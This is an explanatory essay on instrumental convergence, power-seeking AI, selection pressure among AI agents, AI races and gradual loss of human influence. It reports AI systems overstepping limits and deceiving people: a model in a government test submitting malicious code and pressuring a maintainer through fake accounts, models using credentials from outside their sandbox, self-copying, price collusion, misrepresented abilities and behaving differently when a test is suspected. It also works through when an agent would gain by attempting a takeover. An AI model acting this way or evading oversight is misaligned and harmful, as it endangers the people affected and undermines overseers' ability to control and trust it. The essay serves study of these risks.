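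Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five things that would help with most final goals: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. An agent could seek these things without an urge, just as most people file a tax return because it saves them trouble.

For a software agent, keeping the same goals may matter more than survival. An agent that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy if another will carry on with its goal. But an agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises, for example by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake.

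Omohundro also expected these systems to become consistent, since inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. But removing inconsistencies takes effort, and Bostrom notes that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

### From useful to worth pursuing

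Philosophers have objected that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many of his goals, but trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

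With the usually unstated premises included, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent pursues some goal fairly consistently.
2. The goal is about the state of the world, and not only about the agent's next answer.
3. The agent plans far enough ahead for extra power to pay off.
4. Extra power would make the goal more likely to be achieved.
5. The agent realises this and can see a way to gain power.
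6. It expects the attempt to succeed often enough to justify the cost and the risk.
7. It has no other aim or rule that outweighs the gain.

It follows that the agent will try to gain power. Short versions of the argument often go straight from the fourth premise to this conclusion.

Whether the premise about success holds can change an agent's behaviour while its goal stays the same. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of achieving its goal if it keeps to its limits, and a 90% chance if it succeeds in taking over more computers. If people catch it trying, they shut it down for good. The attempt is worthwhile only if the takeover has more than a two-thirds chance of succeeding. An agent that puts this chance at 50% will keep to its limits, but a more capable agent with the same goal that puts it at 80% will try to take over the computers.

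### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a mathematical version of instrumental convergence for simple artificial worlds. Imagine an agent in front of two doors. The left door leads to room A, where the agent must stay. The right door leads to a hallway, from which it can go to room B, C or D and stay there. The agent cares only about which room it ends up in.

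We don't know which rooms the agent likes, so suppose the values of the four rooms are independent random draws from the same distribution. Each room is then equally likely to be the best one. The agent should go left if the best room is A and right if it is B, C or D, so the right-hand door is the better choice in three cases out of four. With $n$ rooms beyond the hallway, the share is

$\frac{n}{n+1}$

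which comes to 99% for 99 rooms. If room A stands for being switched off, most goals give the agent reason to avoid it, simply because it is one ending among many.

The result doesn't depend on the values being random. Suppose room A is worth 10 to an agent and the others are worth 3, 2 and 1, so the agent goes left. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the rooms, and in 18 of them the 10 is behind the right-hand door, so the agent goes right. Turner and colleagues prove that if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, as the three rooms do here, then whatever numbers we start with, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. When they write that "most" goals favour keeping options open, they mean most of these rearrangements.

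They define the power of a position $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals:

$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s) - R(s)\right]$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total reward the agent collects from $s$ onwards if it makes the best possible choices, and $R(s)$ is the reward for already being at $s$, which the agent can't affect. The discount rate $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. The fraction in front keeps the result finite, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over goals. If room values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, room A has a power of 0.5 and the hallway 0.75.

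The video game Pac-Man works in a similar way. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen forever, but a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. For most ways of scoring those situations, including ones quite unlike the real game's, the best strategy avoids an immediate death.

Gaining power isn't always the best choice, though. In another of their examples, a roundabout route can lead to any of three endings, while a direct route can lead to only two of them. The roundabout route gives the agent more power (0.75 against 0.67), but it is the best choice only a third of the time, because the agent should go directly whenever it prefers one of the two nearer endings.

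### Why the theorem doesn't describe trained systems

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and an agent that can see everything relevant and always makes the best choice. In real tasks, agents lack some of this information, and trained agents rarely find the best possible strategy. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

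They also treat the reward as the agent's goal. But *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training strengthens whatever thinking led to reward in the past, which needn't produce an agent that aims at reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the right.

Even if trained agents did have goals like those in the theorem, we couldn't work out which goals training will produce by counting the possible ones. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could have those values swapped, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that Thorstad doesn't. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime. Developers don't assign rewards at random either. Turner and colleagues accept this, but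 think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to change. If we replace room A with a hundred connected rooms where the agent only counts sheep, most rearrangements favour the left-hand door, so we could apparently make an AI harmless just by telling it about these rooms. That seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that the rooms are nearly the same and value them alike. So the number of rooms was never a good guide to how an agent would treat shutdown.

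A later result applies more directly to trained systems. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals that fit an agent's training, and argued that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open question whether today's leading systems treat shutdown as a loss at all.

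### Gallow's weaker biases

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asks what it would probably do. This assumes the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals. In a single choice between two options, its desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the options are.

With three or more options, there is a small bias towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose two options have certain outcomes and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the values of all the outcomes are drawn from the same bell curve, each certain option is the best about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%. The coin toss's value is the average of its two outcomes' values, so it is less often the highest. In an illustration by Gallow, the three options have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being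 the best.

Gallow finds two other biases, one towards keeping one's desires and one towards options that leave more choices for later, but no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, because an agent can't easily foresee what it would choose afterwards. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

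This fits the three-in-four result. The agent at the doors has four complete plans, one for each room, and each is equally likely to be the best. Three of them begin with the right-hand door, so the bias toward that door comes entirely from the second choice. AI risk therefore depends on whether taking power from people is more like entering the hallway or more like entering room A. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that taking power might close off options, since it could leave an AI with fewer agents to interact with.

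Gallow's method gives every possible world a separate random value, so two worlds that differ by one grain of sand could be ranked best and worst. Real goals usually assign similar values to similar worlds. An agent that values paperclips will prefer almost any world with more of them, and resources help to make paperclips. Random desires are therefore a poor model of the goals that training produces, which limits Gallow's argument as much as it limits the theorem.

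In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney replies to both Gallow and Thorstad. Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it is often of little use for predicting what agents will do. If one door leads to rooms A and B and another to C and D, neither gives more power for every possible goal. But a door that led to all four rooms would be at least as good as either, whatever the agent wanted. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would give them access to almost any outcome. So the claim may be a poor guide to ordinary agents but still apply to the ones people worry about most.

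Philosophers also dispute whether an agent has reason to keep its goals. Gallow agrees with Bostrom and Omohundro that it usually does, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can give up its goals without being irrational about means and ends.

### Limited goals and short deadlines

An agent has less use for power if its task is small. Gallow describes one whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop new technology or hoard resources would only delay the milk.

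The bias in the theorem also disappears when the agent doesn't plan far ahead. If $\gamma$ is 0, the agent cares only about its next step, so it compares room A with the hallway and ignores the rooms beyond. When the hallway's own value is drawn from the same distribution as room A's, each door is the better choice half the time.

Bostrom replies that even a modest goal can give an agent reason to seek unlimited resources. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep building equipment to check the count, since each check makes success slightly more certain. But this reasoning holds only if checking has no downside for the agent and there is nothing it would rather do. A deadline or a small penalty for using resources would stop the agent.

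Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by giving agents small jobs, much as in Drexler's proposal for separate AI services. But companies also give their agents long projects, which require planning ahead. A deadline also doesn't rule out every kind of misconduct. An agent with one hour to finish a job can't spend a year gaining influence, but it can still use a password without permission.

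### When cooperation pays better

Agents can often get more by trading than by fighting. In the earlier example, an agent with a 60% chance of achieving its goal within its limits needed a two-thirds chance of a successful takeover to make the attempt worthwhile. If cooperating with people raised its chance of achieving the goal to 85%, it would need a more than 94% chance of a successful takeover.

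Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states. States seek power, but they don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI could likewise want some power without wanting it enough to wipe out humanity. Bostrom accepts that rivals with similar abilities complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

An agent that cooperates only because it benefits will stop when it no longer benefits. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It works peacefully with people until it finds it could calculate more digits without them, then immediately changes its behaviour. A small amount of real concern for people would be more reliable if it outweighed whatever the agent could gain by harming them.

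### What a catastrophe would also require

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the case for catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070. The table follows Thorstad's summary and adds what each premise depends on.

| Carlsmith's premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| People become able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost | Technical progress |
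| They have strong incentives to do so | Demand from companies and governments |
| Well-aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | Flaws in training that testing misses |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | Instrumental convergence, including the unstated premises |
| This grows until humanity has lost all its power | People's failure to stop it |
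| That loss is an existential catastrophe | A judgement about the value of such a future |

Instrumental convergence mainly supports the premise about seeking power. It also gives some support to the premise about alignment, because it is hard to find useful goals that power wouldn't help with. All six premises have to be true. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true is about 26%. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5% in 2021, raised to more than 10% the following year.

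Thorstad argues that an AI catastrophe would require agents to do much more than seek some power. They would have to want it so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad doubts that an AI with a good understanding of morality would disempower humanity. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

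For an initial failure to lead to extinction, it would also have to spread worldwide, and people would have to fail both to stop it and to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on separate evidence for each of these steps. People live in many different places and conditions, so some might survive and adapt even after an unprecedented disaster.

### What AI agents did in 2026

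A drive for power can look like over-persistence, because the chess robot, like an over-persistent agent, breaks into computers to complete its task. But an over-persistent agent breaks a rule because it is stuck, and stops once it finishes the job. An agent with a general tendency to gain power would also take access it didn't need, keep it afterwards, or resist being shut down between jobs.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

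The institute then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model attacked no less often when the researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. This weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, because a model can give the right moral reasons in conversation and still act against them during a task.

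The incident looks most like over-persistence. Pressuring the maintainer was an attempt to gain influence over someone, so it is a small example of the conduct Omohundro predicted. But nothing the institute reported suggests that the model was seeking influence beyond the test. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), a description that would be true on either interpretation.

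Anthropic also measures how often its models reach outside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment for running programs. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). These figures don't show whether a model went outside because of a drive for power, over-persistence or a misunderstanding of the limits. They do count against the idea that more capable models always break more rules, since the newer Mythos 5.2 broke them in far fewer scenarios than Mythos 5.

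The fall may be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in a separate UK government test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspected a test in 96% of cases, behaved perfectly in all of those, and went out of bounds in 39% of the rest would have a measured rate of only 1.6%. This calculation combines figures from two tests, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. But a low rate is weaker evidence of good conduct when the model may know it is being tested.

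In October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, covering the company's models as of July. Anthropic judged that these models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, and METR's best guess was that this was correct. However, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

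The review is not evidence of a drive for power or of over-persistence. METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability keeps an agent from seeing a way to gain power or expecting to succeed. A more capable model could do both without any change in its goals.

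## How competition can favour agents that gain power

AI agents that gain power could become common even if none of them seeks power. Suppose an online shop tries several AI sales agents with slightly different instructions. One asks customers for access to their email, which helps it sell more. The shop drops the others and runs more copies of this one, and rival shops imitate it. Before long, most sales agents can read their customers' email, although no agent or shop planned that.

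Agents vary, and people make more copies of the ones that bring in more users, money or compute. This process is called *selection*. Instrumental convergence requires an agent to work out that power would help with its goal, but selection works even on agents that can't plan.

Suppose a type of agent starts at 1% of the population, and in every round of copying it grows by a fraction $s$ relative to the rest. If $p_n$ is its share after $n$ rounds, then

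$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{1}{99}(1+s)^n$

The type reaches half of the population when the right-hand side equals 1. That takes about 48 rounds with a 10% advantage, about 11 with a 50% advantage and about 460 with a 1% advantage. The early growth is easy to miss because, with a 10% advantage, the type is still only 9% of the population after 24 rounds. It has a majority 25 rounds later. Reaching that majority takes about half a century if companies replace their agents once a year, but less than a year if they replace them every week.

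### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection could cost people control of their future. The argument by Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, has roughly six premises:

1. AI agents will differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of agent will spread faster than others.
4. Competition will be strong enough for these differences to outweigh what developers intend.
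5. Selection of this kind usually favours selfish behaviour.
6. People could not control selfish agents that are more intelligent than they are.

The first three are the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and AI meets them easily. Companies adapt agents to different jobs, reuse designs and training data, and copy whatever sells. The second condition requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next, not exact copies.

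Hendrycks supports the fourth premise with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform far better but are much harder to understand. Hendrycks expects competition to keep reducing safety in this way. Some developers might build unselfish agents, but others would build less scrupulous agents that outcompete the unselfish ones.

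"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught, so Hendrycks expects it to do better. A company is also less likely to switch off an agent that has become part of its daily operations. Agents that are hard to remove will therefore last longer, even if nobody designed them to be.

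The example about the law leaves out how other people react. If customers can tell the two agents apart, many will prefer the one that never cheats, and its extra business may be worth more than what the other gains by cheating. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on how often cheating goes unnoticed.

### Breeding under human control

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants spread faster, but the prediction of selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses what to copy. Dogs also meet the conditions, but breeders wanted obedient dogs and killed aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding, so many breeds became meek.

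AI development differs from biology in other ways. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution mostly makes small changes. Companies also borrow ideas from each other's products, so a useful feature can spread without the rest of the agent that first had it.

Competition has even made some technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and an accident can ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Regulation has also made aviation and nuclear power safer.

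Enforcing laws can reduce or reverse a type of agent's competitive advantage. Suppose inspectors remove some agents of the type with a 10% advantage in every round. If they remove 5%, the type needs about 104 rounds to make up half of the population instead of 48. If they remove 10%, it shrinks. To shrink a type with a 50% advantage, they would have to remove more than a third each round.

This depends on people noticing the problem. A plane crash is obvious, but an agent that hides its mistakes looks just like one that makes none. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than aeroplanes or reactors, and that its makers understand it less well. They reply that farmers bred crops and animals for centuries without understanding genetics, though they also mention that some potato varieties turned poisonous.

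*Evolvable AI*, by the biologist Viktor Müller with Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Boudry objected that the danger was further off than the paper claimed. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that even breeding can go wrong, because testers see only an AI's behaviour and can miss rare failures. For example, if an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. A million copies that each do one task a day would cause about ten disasters a day.

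Both sides agree that AIs that copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous. According to Müller and colleagues, AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit prompting, some by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, an institute behind the work, reports that the researchers want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control.

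### Two markets for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how selection affects language models (LLMs). They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different instructions and set them all the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit per token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers took the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, had Claude rewrite them with some variation, and gave the new version to a replacement agent.

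| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No market, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

These are averages over ten runs. The agents never learned the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so none could have planned this. In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent at the end descended from one original agent.

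The change with random replacement was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting tends to make instructions more thorough. Some of the rise to 94% may therefore not be due to selection.

The market that fined mistakes supports Boudry and Friederich, because competition there produced accurate agents. The other market supports Hendrycks. It did not reward accuracy, and accuracy collapsed because models need tokens to work through a problem. Neither market tested whether agents gain power, and the researchers built the copying into the experiment. But a company that rewards its agents for results could make them less honest in the same way, if honesty puts them at a disadvantage and nobody checks for it.

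### A race to build the first AI

Competition also affects how careful developers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ (mu), and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

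A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e$ is 0, teams don't mind who wins. If $e$ is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

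$\frac{\varepsilon se}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$

If this value is greater than 1, teams choose full safety. Having more teams or more enmity lowers the safety level. A larger $\mu$ raises it, because the winner then depends more on skill and less on who takes risks.

The table gives the probability of disaster when $\mu$ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

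| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When every team knows everything, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level is its lead divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. If $e$ is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 takes an 80% risk of disaster.

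Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If $\mu$ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that only the first AI matters. But some safety work makes products better, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. The model is a much better fit for precautions that customers never notice, such as a long test for rare failures.

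### The race in 2026

The leading companies now resemble teams that know each other's capabilities, because independent testers rank their public AI systems and the leads are small. The model predicts that they will take few precautions, and some of their actions in 2026 fit that prediction. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Governments also worry about falling behind. President Trump accepted "guardrails" on AI provided they don't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026).

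But companies have also delayed work for safety. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. China plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026), although such rules could slow Chinese companies.

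These cases show that some companies take precautions even while racing. We can't tell from them how much competition has reduced safety, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have done without rivals. An eleven-day pause is also a small sacrifice for a company whose rivals are months behind, and a much larger one for a company whose rivals are days behind.

### Whether AIs would restrain one another

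Many powerful agents with different aims might keep each other in check. An agent that tried to seize everything would threaten the other agents' goals as well as people's, so the other agents would have reason to stop it. States have often allied against a state that was becoming too strong.

Other agents can stop one agent's attempt to gain power only if they notice it and are strong enough together to defeat it. They also need to be different enough to avoid the shared blind spots that copies of one model have. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when such copies fail together, the failure can look like genuine agreement.

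A balance of power also protects only those who have power. Suppose three AIs each control 30% of the world's resources and people control the other 10%. The AIs don't fight each other, because each would lose more in a war than it could gain. But if people can't defend their share, the AIs can divide it peacefully among themselves and end up with a third of the resources each.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story that ends with three automated organisations covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. People have no part in the agreement and eventually lose the resources they need to survive.

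The AIs might have reasons to include people in rules that protect property. An AI that helps to rob the weakest party could be the weakest party next time, so it may prefer rules that protect everyone. Hanson made a similar point about the institutions that would keep peace among AIs. This reason is weaker if the AIs can tell people from AIs and write rules that cover only AIs.

### Failure without a culprit

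In slower versions of Andrew Critch's story, nobody makes a hostile agreement. Companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, too quickly for regulators to follow. They also supply people with very cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm. Eventually, the companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

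Critch varies the details, so that software replaces the engineers before the managers or banks automate instead of losing their customers, but the outcome stays the same. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its business, so correcting a single company or AI system wouldn't stop the process. Critch wants developers to give AI agents strong preferences against harming people, and wants society to reduce the competitive pressure.

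It isn't obvious why the owners of these companies would lose out. An AI that faithfully served its shareholders, who need water as much as anyone, could automate as fully and produce as efficiently as one that didn't, so it need not fall behind.

The story is more convincing about resources that everyone shares. Suppose a company can earn $100 million by draining a lake, but doing so causes $1 billion in damage, split equally among the owners of 100 companies, including its own. Its owners lose only $10 million, so an AI that faithfully served them would drain the lake. If every company does the same, all the owners end up worse off. Better-aligned agents wouldn't solve this, but a law against draining lakes would, if governments could still enforce it. Critch notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and that its effects vary by industry.

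### Experiments on cooperation

Groups of AI agents have both cooperated and cheated in experiments, and either can be bad for people. Pilgrim and colleagues describe work by Yingtao Tian in which an AI wrote strategic guidance for two selling agents, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices. This would have cost real customers money. In another study they describe, agents that bid for contracts could rewrite their own instructions. They began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result.

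Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran a game in which agents could give resources to one another. The most successful half survived each round of selection, and new agents received advice from the survivors before choosing a strategy. Over ten generations under the same rules, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Agents built on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable rise.

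Scarcity can make agents aggressive. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) cites a simulation by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-4o and Gemini agents had attack rates above 80% when resources were scarce. But *The Energy Society* (2026) describes mixed results from other simulations. Pressure to survive made agents in a debate compete too hard and do worse at the task, but it made agents in a simulated society cooperate more. Agents also cooperated more when they met repeatedly and when their group had a rival.

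Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025 in simple games with nothing real at stake. They give little reason to expect either peace or war among more capable agents, but they suggest that the rules of the game strongly affect how the agents behave.

### Legal rights for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) propose changing the rules so that humans and AIs both gain more from peace than from conflict. AI systems are now property, and their owners can shut them down or retrain them at will, backed by courts and police. A misaligned AI that can plan would therefore expect people to stop it from pursuing its goal, and people would expect it to resist. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts both sides in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off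 at peace.

The table illustrates this with invented values. The first number in each pair is what people get, and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI leaves people alone, people get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1.

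The threat of legal punishment does little to deter an AI that already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving it a right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either. Such a right benefits the AI only by making people worse off by the same amount, and people can't credibly promise to respect it as AI grows more capable.

They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People could then pay an AI in compute for, say, a cancer cure. Both sides gain from each deal, and the prospect of many more deals makes peace worth more than victory. In the example, if trade adds 4 to what each side gets from peace, both get 7, which is better than the 5 they could get from a surprise attack. (A contract in which each side simply promised not to destroy the other would be useless, since the victim of a breach couldn't sue.)

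Trade doesn't guarantee peace, even in this example. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so peace depends on each side trusting the other not to attack. The gains from trade must also stay large, because peace stops being attractive in this example once they fall below 2. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to offer for longer than many assume. Even an AI that is better at everything may prefer to pay people for some tasks and spend its own time on more valuable ones. They limit the argument to AIs of roughly human ability, which might win a conflict but could also lose it.

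Their model also treats all AIs as one player. They defend this by arguing that copies of the first AGI may share goals and act together. If several AIs have different goals, one might attack even while the others profit from peace. Or the AIs might trade mostly with each other, as the companies in Critch's story do, and have little to lose by excluding people.

Property rights could also strengthen selection. An agent with its own money can rent compute to run more copies of itself, so the agents that earn the most would multiply without anyone choosing them. Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and Müller and colleagues all consider such unsupervised copying dangerous. Lawmakers could let AIs own property but forbid them to copy themselves, though the ban would be hard to enforce on an AI that receives compute in exchange for its work.

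## How human influence could shrink as AI is adopted

People could lose influence even if no AI agent breaks a rule or tries to gain power. A company that lets an AI choose its suppliers because the AI does it more cheaply gives up some of its decisions, and millions of such choices could add up to a large loss of human influence. How quickly that happens depends on how much people use AI as well as on what AI can do.

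### A quarter of American workplaces

By December 2026, 25.0% of US business establishments used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Firms expect the share to reach 28.2% within six months. If it kept rising at that rate, half of establishments would use AI in about four years, but it could happen sooner, since adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use AI.

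These figures don't measure how much each firm relies on AI. The survey asks about use "in any business function", so a firm that uses AI to draft one newsletter a month counts the same as one that uses it to answer every customer. Many workers also use AI only occasionally. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) cites data from the polling company Gallup for the third quarter of 2026, when 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) puts weekly use at 28%.

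AI has so far replaced few people outright. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count misses jobs that employers left unfilled, but it shows no steady rise. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman considers the wave of layoffs delayed, while sceptics think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output.

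### Whether organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effect on society more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They want to find out whether testing could safely go faster, rather than assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles or that today's rules must stay.

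Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they had earlier called AI a "normal" technology, but they also counted electricity and the internet as normal, so they did not mean that AI's effects would be small.

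The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

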